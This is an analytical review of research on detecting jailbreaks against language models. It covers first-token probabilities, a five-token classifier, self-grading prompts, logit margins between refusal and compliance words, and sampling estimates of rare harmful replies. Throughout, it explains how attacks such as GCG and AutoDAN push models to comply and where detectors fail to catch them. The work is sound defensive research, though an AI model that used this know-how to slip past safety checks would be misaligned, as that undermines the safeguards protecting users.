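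### When a jailbreak makes the model more confident

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* gives several possible reasons why a jailbreak would lower the model's confidence in its first token. The added text may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, or the prompt may be unlike anything in the training data. Safety training may also keep some probability on refusal words even when an attack succeeds, so that the first token's probability is split between refusing and complying.

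That competition would lower confidence only while neither refusal nor compliance is clearly more likely. Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure". After the plain request, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.98, so the confidence is 0.98. A jailbreak that works half the time might bring both words to 0.5, lowering the confidence to 0.5. A stronger jailbreak that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98 raises it back to 0.98. Like entropy, confidence doesn't depend on which word is most likely, so a firm refusal and firm compliance look the same.

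Some automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with compliant words. Candogan and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the attacker tries to make one particular first token as probable as possible. The attacker does this by minimising the loss L = −ln p, where p is that token's probability. The derivative of L is p − 1 with respect to the token's own logit, which is negative, and with respect to any other token's logit it is that other token's probability, which is positive. Reducing the loss therefore tends to raise the wanted token's logit and lower the others. Candogan and colleagues use this to explain why most logits fall under attack, though they stress that it is not a full proof. The same calculation also implies that a very successful attack of this kind leaves the model highly confident in its first token.

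Vicuna's results fit this. Without the added instruction, the AUC of first-token confidence on Vicuna-7B was 0.17 for AutoDAN and 0.03 for GCG. The model was usually more confident after an attack than after a harmless prompt, so a detector looking for low confidence would have flagged mostly harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B the corresponding values were 0.89 and 0.99. Weak safety training probably explains the difference, because a model that is unlikely to refuse gives little probability to refusal tokens, and its confidence in a compliant first token stays high. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 89% of GCG prompts succeeded against the undefended Vicuna-13B, compared with 13% against Llama-3-8B.

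Harmless prompts can also produce low confidence. A reply to a request for a story can reasonably begin with "Once", "The" or a character's name, and the model may spread its probability over all of them. A question with a standard answer allows fewer reasonable openings. The detector's performance therefore depends on the harmless prompts it receives as well as on the attacks.

### A classifier for the first five tokens

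Candogan and colleagues avoid having to decide in advance whether attacks raise or lower confidence. Their method, single-pass detection, gives a classifier the largest probabilities at the start of the reply and lets it learn the pattern from examples. At each of the first five positions they take the 50 likeliest tokens and calculate

hᵢ = −ln pᵢ

for each of them. The result is 250 numbers, which describe how the probability is spread but not which words have it. The classifier is a support vector machine, a standard method that finds a boundary between two labelled groups, in this case attacks and harmless prompts. A "single pass" here means one run of the model on the user's prompt, but the model still has to generate four tokens before the detector can read the fifth position.

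This approach needs labelled attacks. For Llama 2, Candogan and colleagues trained the classifier on 100 GCG prompts, 100 AutoDAN prompts and 400 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and QNLI, a set of short factual questions. On new prompts from the same sources, the classifier caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and all AutoDAN attacks, and it flagged 0.25% of AlpacaEval prompts and no QNLI questions.

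The classifier was less accurate on Vicuna-13B. It still caught 99% of GCG and 96% of AutoDAN prompts, but only 79% of PAIR prompts and 84% of prompts from PAP, an attack that relies on persuasion. It also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. The same kind of classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts much more cleanly when trained on hidden states instead of the 250 probabilities. It flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts on Vicuna, though it caught fewer PAP attacks. The largest output probabilities evidently lack much of the information that distinguishes jailbreaks from harmless prompts in Vicuna.

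The number of labelled attacks the method needs also depends on the model. With one example of each attack type, the detector caught 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2 and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. With the same number of examples on Vicuna, it caught 76.3% of attacks and flagged 23.1% of harmless prompts, and it still flagged 11.8% of them with up to 200 examples of each type. Training the classifier takes a few seconds once the examples exist. Checking a prompt took 0.23 seconds on Llama 2 and 0.36 seconds on Vicuna, compared with about 20 seconds or more for SmoothLLM.

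OpenAI reveals only its models' five most likely tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five. The detector caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false-positive rates between 9.5% and 13.3%. The GPT-4 result is based on only 40 attacks. Reading 25 tokens also takes longer, and a harmful answer may have begun by then, but the operator can hold the text back until the check is complete.

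In a further experiment on Vicuna, Candogan and colleagues added an instruction to the harmless prompts telling the model to begin its reply with a set phrase, and 96.5% of the replies did so. The classifier's false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. Because the requests themselves were unchanged, the drop suggests that at least some of the original false alarms came from ordinary uncertainty about how to begin a reply.

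### Asking the model for a grade

SelfGrader, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does not look at the reply to the user's prompt. It places the prompt inside a new question that asks a model to grade how malicious the prompt is, on a scale that starts at 0. The model that does the grading can be the same one that would answer the user. SelfGrader then reads the logits of the number tokens at the first position of the answer and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the score is the average grade, weighted by probability:

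s = Σᵥ v × p(v)

Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, keeps information that a single written grade loses. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "9" a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding outputs "4", but the average is 6.25.

The method also asks the opposite question, how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two scores:

S = ½ s₊ + ½ (Q − 1 − s₋)

Here s₊ is the score for maliciousness, s₋ is the score for harmlessness and Q is the number of possible grades. With grades from 0 to 9, a prompt that scores 7.7 for maliciousness and 1.6 for harmlessness gets ½ × 7.7 + ½ × (9 − 1.6) = 7.55. The detector blocks any prompt that scores above the middle of the scale, which is 4.5 here. For Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used grades from 0 to 100 and kept only the most likely fifth, to reduce the influence of grades with tiny probabilities.

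SelfGrader needs no training on attacks, but it relies on example prompts with suitable grades, which are included in each grading question. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write these examples, then filtered the results and inspected them by hand. Without the examples, the share of jailbreak prompts that got past the detector on Llama-3-8B rose from 2.5% to 70.3%. The detector also needs both of its grading questions. Removing the one about harmlessness raised the false-positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%, and removing the one about maliciousness let 48.5% of attacks through.

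The main test on Llama-3-8B used six kinds of attack. SelfGrader let through none of the AutoDAN prompts, 2% of the GCG prompts and 1.3% of 1,000 jailbreaks posted online. It did worst on harmful requests in Bengali, letting through 11.7%. These rates measure the detector better than the attack success rate does, because Llama-3-8B refused most of the attacks on its own, and only about 10% succeeded without a detector.

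SelfGrader raised few false alarms on harmless prompts. It flagged none of the mathematics or programming tasks, 1.4% of AlpacaEval prompts, and 6.3% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues report that on Qwen2.5-7B it blocked all of more than 2,000 attacks and no harmless prompts, a perfect result that would be worth checking independently. SelfGrader again had trouble with Vicuna-13B, whose vocabulary has single tokens only for the grades 0 to 9. There it missed 55.2% of the jailbreaks from the internet and 36.8% of the Bengali requests.

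Asking the two grading questions adds much more time than reading the reply's own probabilities. On Llama-3-8B the questions took 0.77 seconds, while the model took 0.86 seconds to process a prompt without any detector. If the reply starts only after the check, a user whose prompt passes would wait almost twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between SelfGrader's score and the grade that the intended safety rules would give. The bound is the sum of several possible errors, including mistakes in the example grades and the model not following those examples. The score is accurate if all these errors are small, but the bound does not guarantee accuracy if the model is a poor grader, as Vicuna-13B may be.

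### Did the detectors learn to recognise intent?

High scores on these tests show that a detector can separate the chosen attacks from the chosen harmless prompts, but not that it recognises harmful intent, because the two groups also differ in length, style and topic. The harmless prompts for Free Jailbreak Detection include a request to explain the stages of group development, while its attacks contain long passages of role-play, code or gibberish. Candogan and colleagues' QNLI questions are often a single sentence, while their AutoDAN prompts are too long to fit fully into another classifier they tried. A detector could do well on either test by flagging unusual prompts, whether or not the request is harmful.

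Candogan and colleagues ran an experiment on Vicuna that helps to separate form from intent. They trained the detector on one type of attack and tested it on others. The table gives the percentage of attacks it caught:

| Trained on | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 36.0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 34.0 | 13.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

The GCG and AutoDAN prompts started from the same lists of harmful requests, so their intent was much the same. Yet training the detector on one attack did not help it detect the other at all, which suggests it had not learned to recognise that intent. PAIR and PAP prompts are both fluent rewrites by a language model, and training on PAIR carried over well to PAP. Candogan and colleagues conclude that a detector needs examples from the same family of attacks, though not of the exact attack it will face.

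First-token confidence may explain why detection failed to transfer between GCG and AutoDAN. On Vicuna-13B, without the added instruction, the AUC of this confidence score was 0.52 for GCG and 0.05 for AutoDAN. AutoDAN therefore made the model unusually confident, while GCG left its confidence about the same as after a harmless prompt. Because of this difference, a decision boundary fitted to one attack would not necessarily detect the other.

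Harmless prompts of an unfamiliar type can also cause false alarms. When Candogan and colleagues tried their Vicuna detector on programming tasks, which were not in its training data, it flagged 67.6% of them. Adding 200 training examples from each of two new sources of harmless prompts cut the rate to 8.6%. The Llama 2 detector flagged only 0.2% of the programming tasks without any extra training, so the problem varies by model. But an operator who trained the Vicuna detector on general conversation could have blocked most of the harmless requests that programmers sent.

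SelfGrader was tested on the most demanding harmless prompts, those in OR-Bench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and vocabulary. Its low false-positive rate there suggests that it does more than react to alarming words. However, what it treats as harmful depends on the examples in the grading question. When Zhang and colleagues added medical questions to the list of content to block, the share of medical exam questions it blocked rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while false alarms on everyday instructions barely changed. This flexibility is useful to an operator, but it means the score reflects a particular set of rules rather than a fixed measure of danger.

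None of the harmless test sets in the three papers consists of prompts in jailbreak format, such as a request for a cake recipe inside a jailbreak's role-play text. SelfGrader might well flag such prompts, because its grading question covers jailbreak techniques as well as the request itself. The result is harder to predict for a detector that uses the reply's own probabilities. The model might answer the cake question with complete confidence, or the role-play text might make its first token less certain, just as a real attack does. Later work on the balance between refusal and compliance did measure false alarms on such prompts.

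## Can the drift from refusal to compliance be followed token by token?

First-token detectors miss any shift between refusal and compliance later in the reply. Park and colleagues' method, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks the balance between the two throughout the reply. It requires no training and uses only logits, but it needs more of them than commercial interfaces usually provide.

### The margin at each step

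The method starts from two fixed lists of English words and phrases. The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", and the compliance list has 21, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". Park and colleagues split the entries into tokens, which gives 36 to 52 tokens per list, depending on the model. At each step t they average the ten highest logits from each list and subtract one average from the other:

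Sₜ = μ_compliance(t) − μ_refusal(t)

This is the compliance–refusal margin, which is positive when the model favours the compliance words and negative when it favours the refusal words. In the example from the first section, "Sure" had a logit of 0 and "Sorry" a logit of 2, so lists containing only those two words would give a margin of −2. At temperature 1, that makes "Sorry" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "Sure". If the two words swapped logits, the margin would become +2, but entropy and first-token confidence would stay the same.

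Subtracting one average from the other matters because the two rise and fall together from step to step, with a correlation of 0.979. Across 11 of the study's 12 combinations of model and attack, the margin averaged over the reply predicted jailbreak success with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal average alone and 0.518 for the compliance average alone.

Park and colleagues summarise the margins of a reply in several ways. S₀ is the margin before generation, calculated at the last token of the prompt. S̄ is the mean margin over all the tokens of the reply, and S̄₁:₅ is the mean over the first five. The crossing time is the first step at which refusal words dominate:

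t_cross = min {t ≥ 1 : Sₜ < 0}

A reply whose margin never drops below zero ranks behind all those whose margin does. A sign reversal occurs when S₀ is positive but S̄ is negative. Suppose a five-token reply has S₀ = 3 and margins of 3, 1, −1, −3 and −2. Its crossing time is 3 because the third margin is the first below zero. Its mean margin, S̄, is −0.4, so the reply shows a sign reversal.

In an ordinary autoregressive model, the logits at the last token of the prompt determine the first token of the reply. S₀ and S₁ should therefore be practically the same, and their AUCs in the study differ by only 0.001 on each model. S₀ is in effect another first-token measure, so only the later steps add anything new. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral received the same harmful question in two jailbreaks. The margin crossed zero at step 5 in the failed attack and at step 42 in the successful one.

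### Comparing different models and attacks

Park and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) against three attacks. These were GCG; DeepInception, which puts the request into a template; and multi-turn context manipulation, which leads up to the request over several turns. Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack had 60 harmful prompts, for a total of 720. The models replied using greedy decoding, and Llama Guard classified 285 of the replies as harmful, an attack success rate of 39.6%. Each combination also had 60 benign prompts in the same format as the attack.

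Raw margins are hard to compare between models. On the attack-formatted benign prompts, the average S₀ was between 12.5 and 12.9 for Qwen, depending on the attack, but between 3.1 and 5.3 for Mistral. Relative-position calibration places the successful attacks on a scale that runs from the average harmful prompt to the average attack-formatted benign one:

RP = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful)

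M is the average of either S₀ or S̄ over a group of prompts. M_harmful covers all 60 harmful prompts, including those the model refused. A relative position of 0 means that successful attacks have the same average as the harmful prompts overall, and 1 means that they have the same average as the benign prompts.

For DeepInception on Llama, the mean margin S̄ was −0.11 over the harmful prompts and 0.72 over the benign ones. The published relative position implies an average of about 0.59 for the successful attacks:

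RP = (0.59 − (−0.11)) / (0.72 − (−0.11)) = 0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84

By this measure, Llama's successful jailbreaks looked much more like its answers to harmless requests than like its average response to a harmful one.

The attack success rate affects the calculation because the successful attacks also count towards M_harmful. If a is the attack success rate, then

M_harmful = a × M_success + (1 − a) × M_failed

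Subtracting both sides from M_success gives

M_success − M_harmful = (1 − a) × (M_success − M_failed)

In the Llama example, a is 0.55 and the failed attacks averaged about −0.96, so the displacement is 0.45 × 1.55 = 0.70. As attacks succeed more often, the average harmful prompt moves closer to the average success, so the displacement shrinks in proportion to 1 − a even if the model's behavior within successful and failed attacks stays the same.

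The relative position shrinks by the same factor only if the denominator stays fixed. Suppose the attack in the example succeeded 90% of the time, with the averages for successes and failures unchanged. The numerator would fall from 0.70 to 0.155 and the denominator from 0.83 to 0.285, so the relative position would be 0.54. Park and colleagues are wrong to describe 1 − a as a bound on the displacement. For GCG on Llama, 1 − a is 0.92, but the relative position of S̄ is 3.80.

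They plot the relative positions of S₀ and S̄ as a point for each combination and find that combinations with similar success rates can lie far apart. DeepInception on Llama succeeded 55.0% of the time and GCG on Mistral 56.7%, but their points, (0.35, 0.84) and (0.30, −0.17), are about 1.01 apart. Park and colleagues conclude that the two models fail in different ways. However, part of the distance comes from the calibration. For GCG on Mistral, the benign prompts had a lower mean margin than the harmful ones (−0.52 against 0.16), which reverses the scale. Successful attacks there had a slightly higher margin than the average harmful prompt, as on Llama, but the reversed scale gives them a negative position.

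A test that shuffled the labels of successful and failed attacks found a reliable displacement in seven of the 12 combinations, but in none of the three involving Qwen. For GCG on Qwen, the point lies almost at the origin, which Park and colleagues attribute to the attack's 76.7% success rate. But when they repeated the calibration with only the failed attacks as the harmful reference, which removes the factor 1 − a, the position was still only (0.02, 0.00). The margin on Qwen barely differed between GCG attacks that succeeded and those that failed.

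### What the pooled results hide

Over all 720 harmful prompts, the crossing time predicted jailbreak success with an AUC of 0.784. The AUC was 0.771 for the mean margin over the first five tokens, 0.748 for a refusal-keyword baseline, and only 0.680 for S₀. Because the crossing time may not be known until late in the reply, the five-token mean better indicates how well an early warning could work. A sign reversal occurred in 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones.

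The results for the separate combinations are much less even:

| Model and attack | Successes out of 60 | Crossing time | First five tokens | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, multi-turn | 3 | 0.614 | 0.918 | 0.649 |
| Llama, GCG | 5 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.855 |
| Llama, DeepInception | 33 | 0.799 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| Mistral, multi-turn | 3 | 0.570 | 0.708 | 0.947 |
| Mistral, GCG | 34 | 0.705 | 0.827 | 0.693 |
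| Mistral, DeepInception | 48 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| Qwen, multi-turn | 24 | 0.685 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Qwen, GCG | 46 | 0.519 | 0.550 | 0.540 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 35 | 0.653 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| Gemma, multi-turn | 11 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.510 |
| Gemma, GCG | 20 | 0.629 | 0.693 | 0.725 |
| Gemma, DeepInception | 23 | 0.792 | 0.719 | 0.832 |
| Plain average | | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.702 |

The crossing time has the highest AUC of the three measures when Park and colleagues pool the prompts and the lowest when they average over the combinations. Success rates differ so much between combinations that a measure can do well on the pooled data just by separating the combinations. The 285 successes and 435 failures form 123,975 success-failure pairs, and only 7,541 of them, about 6%, come from the same combination. Ranking the 720 attempts by their combination's success rate alone would give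 a pooled AUC of 0.80, which is higher than the crossing time's.

The averages in the bottom row are more relevant to an operator watching one model, who needs to tell which of several similar prompts will get a harmful answer, but they are uncertain too. The AUC of 0.987 for GCG on Llama depends on five successful attacks, and the keywords' best result, 0.947, depends on three. Without the combination that produced that 0.947, the averages would be 0.689 for the crossing time and 0.680 for the keywords, which reverses their order. The figures may also slightly overstate how well all the measures work, because Park and colleagues oriented them so that a higher value always means better separation, and none is below 0.5. The data give no good reason to prefer the crossing time to a keyword search, and the five-token mean has at most a small advantage over either.

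A classifier trained on 13 features of the margin's trajectory reached a pooled AUC of 0.826. This result is inconclusive because the training and test data came from the same 12 combinations, and the classifier could have learned to tell those combinations apart.

The labels add uncertainty. GPT-4o agreed with Llama Guard on 87.8% of the harmful prompts, and a classifier from the HarmBench project agreed with it on 84.3%. The pooled AUC of the crossing time was 0.804 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.734 with the HarmBench classifier's. Two of the researchers also labelled 240 replies, mainly difficult cases, and classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. Llama Guard matched their verdict on 102 of the remaining 132.

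### Stopping a reply after five tokens

Park and colleagues used the crossing time to decide when to halt a reply. If the margin hasn't dropped below zero by the fifth token, the system stops the reply and gives a standard refusal instead. They present this as an experiment rather than a complete defence. The rule cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but its effect varied between attacks. For DeepInception the rate fell from 57.9% to 3.3%, averaged over the four models, and for GCG from 43.8% to 18.8%. For multi-turn attacks it stayed at 17.1%, because the rule prevented none of the 41 successes.

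The rule can stop many successful attacks without reliably distinguishing them from failed ones. On Qwen, it stopped 41 of the 46 successful GCG attacks, although the crossing time had an AUC of only 0.519. Because crossing times differed so little between successes and failures, the rule probably also halted most of the replies that would have been safe. That does no harm when every prompt is an attack, but it makes the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts crucial.

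The rule raised no false alarms on plain benign queries, which are harmless requests without any jailbreak wrapping. It halts any reply whose margin stays positive for the first five tokens (t_cross > 5), and the formal definition in the paper's appendix makes no exception for harmless prompts. The margin must therefore have been negative at least once within the first five tokens of every plain reply, although one would expect it to stay positive because a model has no reason to refuse such a query.

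The margin can turn negative even when the model is not close to refusing. Once an answer about cooking is under way, the most likely next tokens are probably ordinary words that appear on neither list, so the sign of the margin depends on which list happens to contain the less unlikely tokens. Two other results in the study support this explanation. The rule missed the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so their margins must also have turned negative within five tokens, even though the model complied. On three of the four models, harmless prompts in GCG format also had a negative mean margin. The explanation is still an inference, because the paper doesn't report the crossing times for the plain queries or the number of those queries.

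The crossing time may therefore partly measure how soon a reply moves from its opening words to ordinary text. If so, "refusal dominance" is a misleading name for a negative margin, and a late crossing may only mean that the prompt's format keeps words such as "First" or "Step" likely for longer.

The results on harmless prompts written in an attack format fit this reading. The rule halted 46.0% of them (about 331 of 720), which shows that it reacts strongly to the format. The work on first-token detectors did not include this test. Someone who asks for a harmless story in an elaborate role-play format could lose the answer nearly half the time. How often that would happen in practice depends on how many ordinary prompts resemble jailbreaks, which the study did not measure.

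To reduce these false alarms, Park and colleagues added a gate that halts a reply only if the crossing is late and S₀ was below 6.3. The idea is that harmless prompts usually start with a higher margin than harmful ones in the same format. Across all the models, false alarms on attack-formatted benign prompts fell to 12.6%, but the reduction in attack success also shrank, from 26.5 to 17.1 percentage points.

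| Model | False alarms, original rule | False alarms, gated rule | Reduction in attack success, original rule | Reduction in attack success, gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 52.8% | 6.1% | 17.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Mistral | 45.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 points | 27.8 points |
| Qwen | 47.8% | 0.0% | 40.6 points | 16.1 points |
| Gemma | 37.8% | 0.0% | 20.0 points | 10.6 points |

The gate made little difference on Mistral, where the benign prompts had an average S₀ of 3.1 to 5.3, so most fell below the threshold. On Qwen, even the harmful prompts averaged more than 7, so the gate let many of them through along with the benign ones. A single threshold cannot suit models whose margins have such different scales. An operator could set a threshold for each model, but would need harmless prompts in attack format to do so.

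### The choice of words

Both lists are in English, so the method would need new lists for replies in other languages. They also contain words with many unrelated uses, such as "terms", "rules" and "Next". Because the method splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order, even the digit in "Step 1" can count as a sign of compliance.

Park and colleagues tried five versions of the lists on 60 prompts with Llama. The AUC of the mean margin stayed between 0.964 and 0.989, and even a version with only five entries reached 0.978. They regard this as a sanity check because few of the attacks in that set succeeded. The AUC also measures only how well the margin ranks replies. Adding compliance words raised the average S̄ from −1.44 to 0.52 with little change in the ranking. The crossing time and the halting rule depend on where the margin sits relative to zero, so changing the lists could alter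 which replies the system stops even if the AUC stays the same.

How strongly a word is associated with compliance also varies by model. The researchers compared the tokens with a refusal direction in each model's internal representations. "Sure" was strongly on the compliance side in Llama, at the 90th percentile, but only at the 37.5th in Mistral and the 46.9th in Gemma. "Step" was above the 90th percentile in Llama and Qwen but at the 43.6th in Mistral.

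Deriving the lists from data does not clearly solve the problem. Park and colleagues picked out the words that best distinguished harmful replies from others and counted them in finished texts. The lists reached AUCs around 0.9 on the kind of attack they came from, but averaged about 0.65 on other attacks. Many of the chosen words, such as "phishing" and "rootkit", described the subject of a harmful answer and had little to do with compliance in general.

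### Does the margin reflect what happens inside the model?

A list of words might track the style of a reply rather than the model's tendency to refuse. To check this, Park and colleagues compared the margin with hidden states from a layer halfway through each model. They took the average hidden state at the last token of harmful reference prompts, subtracted the average for harmless ones and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction d, and the projection

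zₜ = hₜ · d

measures how far the hidden state hₜ at step t points towards the harmful or refusing side. If the margin reflects the same tendency, it should fall when the projection rises, so the correlation between them should be negative.

Over steps 0 to 4, the correlation between the margin and the projection had the expected negative sign in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. It was strong on Llama, between −0.70 and −0.79, and weaker on Mistral and Gemma, between −0.14 and −0.46. On Qwen it was negative only for GCG. It was +0.33 for multi-turn attacks and +0.17 for DeepInception, so the margin tended to rise with the projection. The choice of layer made little difference. Ten combinations had the expected sign a quarter of the way through the network, and eleven did three-quarters of the way through.

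Qwen's hidden states contain information that the margin misses. The projection, averaged over the reply, predicted the outcome of attacks on Qwen with an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.551 for the mean margin. Averaged across the four models, the AUCs were 0.826 for the projection and 0.744 for the margin. The fixed word lists are one likely reason for the gap on Qwen, though the study doesn't show whether better lists would close it.

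The direction is also an imperfect measure because, like the probe that Yin and colleagues used, it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than a coming refusal. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared matched attacks and found that an internal harmfulness score could rank successful attacks below failed ones, even when the score recognised harmful intent well.

The last token of the prompt may also be a poor place to look for a refusal direction. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied individual hidden states from a model's processing of a harmful question into its processing of a similar harmless one, to see which would cause a refusal. Over 40 pairs of questions, the effect was strongest at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and then weakened. In their detailed example, on a small Qwen model, it partly recovered at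 the last token. The margin's weak agreement with Park and colleagues' direction could therefore reflect a problem with the direction rather than with the margin. On Qwen, however, the direction predicted the outcome much better than the margin did, so a poor direction can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing replies to a single prompt removes the differences in topic and wrapping that complicate these results. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), three models each answered one jailbreak prompt 100 times at temperature 0.8. In some of the models, the hidden states at the first ten tokens distinguished compliant replies from refusals. The signal was clearest in the late layers of Llama and in the early and middle layers of Gemma. Some of it may reflect words the model had already written by then, such as "Sure" or "Sorry". The experiment covered one prompt and did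 not test the compliance–refusal margin, but the same design would show whether the margin can distinguish compliant replies from refusals when the model, attack and request are all the same.

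## How much harmful probability can lie behind a refusal?

Suppose a model meets a dangerous request with a refusing opening 80% of the time and a complying one 20% of the time. A reply that opens with a refusal still turns harmful in 5% of cases, and one that opens by complying does so in 90%. The total probability of a harmful reply is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

Greedy decoding takes the refusing opening and, in this example, ends in a safe reply. A test that runs the model once in this way records an attack success rate of zero, yet a user whose replies come from sampling gets a harmful one more than one time in five. If p is the probability of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one among n independent samples is

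1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten samples from this model contain a harmful reply with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92. Smaller risks take longer to show:

| Probability per reply | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 22% | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A single refusal is compatible with every row of the table.

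### What thousands of samples bring up

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply:

| Model | Greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
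|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model looks safer depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more. This can happen when models differ in how their risk is spread across requests. For example, one model might have a 0.1% risk on every request, and another a 50% risk on one request in twenty and none on the rest. With one sample per request, the first would fail on 0.1% of requests and the second on 2.5%. After 10,000 samples per request, the first would have failed on practically all of them and the second on only 5%.

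Counting a request as a failure if any of 10,000 replies is harmful also requires a very accurate judge. If a judge mislabelled one safe reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The judge in this experiment must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's replies, because even if every harmful label there were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. It may have made more mistakes on models that word their refusals differently.

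Judges disagree much more than this at smaller scales. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers had a model answer 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8. The share of requests with at least one reply judged harmful was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three evaluation procedures they used. They also warn that such a best-of-100 figure does not estimate the probability of harm per reply. A request counts once whether one or all of its 100 replies were harmful.

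Testing with too few samples also causes errors. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt by a single reply puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful replies at every temperature in its experiments and finds that three or fewer samples per prompt can substantially understate the risk under repeated use. For a service with a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million risk per query means an average of one harmful reply a day and a 63% chance of at least one on a given day.

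Finding such small risks by plain sampling is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use next-token probabilities to save samples. They alter the model's hidden states to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, draw replies from that version and correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events:

risk ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

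Here k is the number of sampled replies, p(yᵢ) is the original model's probability for reply yᵢ, q(yᵢ) is the unsafe version's, and h(yᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives one harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 draws from the unsafe version, the reply comes up about 100 times, and each time it counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the reply's probability under the original model. With 500 draws from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the reply.

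Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 such samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two agreed for most requests. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. Its estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be much too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original model would give.

### Adding up the branches

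Instead of drawing replies at random, one can list the likely ones and add up the probabilities of those that are harmful. Kapoor and colleagues do this to measure harmful reachability. For a prompt x, a model and a length of L tokens, they define it as

H_L(x) = Σ P(y₁, …, y_L | x)

where the sum covers every L-token continuation that a judge labels harmful. Since nobody can list every continuation, they examine a small part of the tree, a procedure they call bounded continuation analysis.

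Starting from the bare prompt, the procedure keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k of them. It repeats this after each kept token until the branches are L tokens long. A judge labels the text at the end of each branch, and the procedure adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches. Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99, k to 2 and L to 8, which gives at most 2⁸ = 256 branches.

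The procedure assigns the probability of discarded tokens to an extra state, "unknown", and leaves the probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. The total probability of the harmful branches is therefore a lower bound. If the harmful branches add up to 0.15 and the unknown state holds 0.10, the true eight-token probability lies between 0.15 and 0.25, provided the judge is right.

The size of the unknown part depends on the two limits. If the tokens kept at every step cover at least 99% of the probability, the branches together hold at least 0.99⁸ = 92.3%. This guarantee fails when two tokens can't cover 99%. In the first section's example, "Sorry" had a probability of 0.665, "I" 0.245 and "Sure" 0.090. The procedure would keep "Sorry" and "I", which cover only 91%, and discard "Sure" with everything that might follow it. If each of the eight steps covered 91%, the finished tree would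 hold 47% of the probability. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail, but they don't report how often it did or how much probability ended up in the unknown state.

The 99% cutoff also hides rare replies. When a model gives its first refusal word a probability of 0.995, the procedure keeps only that word, so a complying opening with a probability of 0.004 never enters the tree. Bounded continuation analysis can reveal harmful alternatives with substantial probability, but not replies that appear once in thousands of samples.

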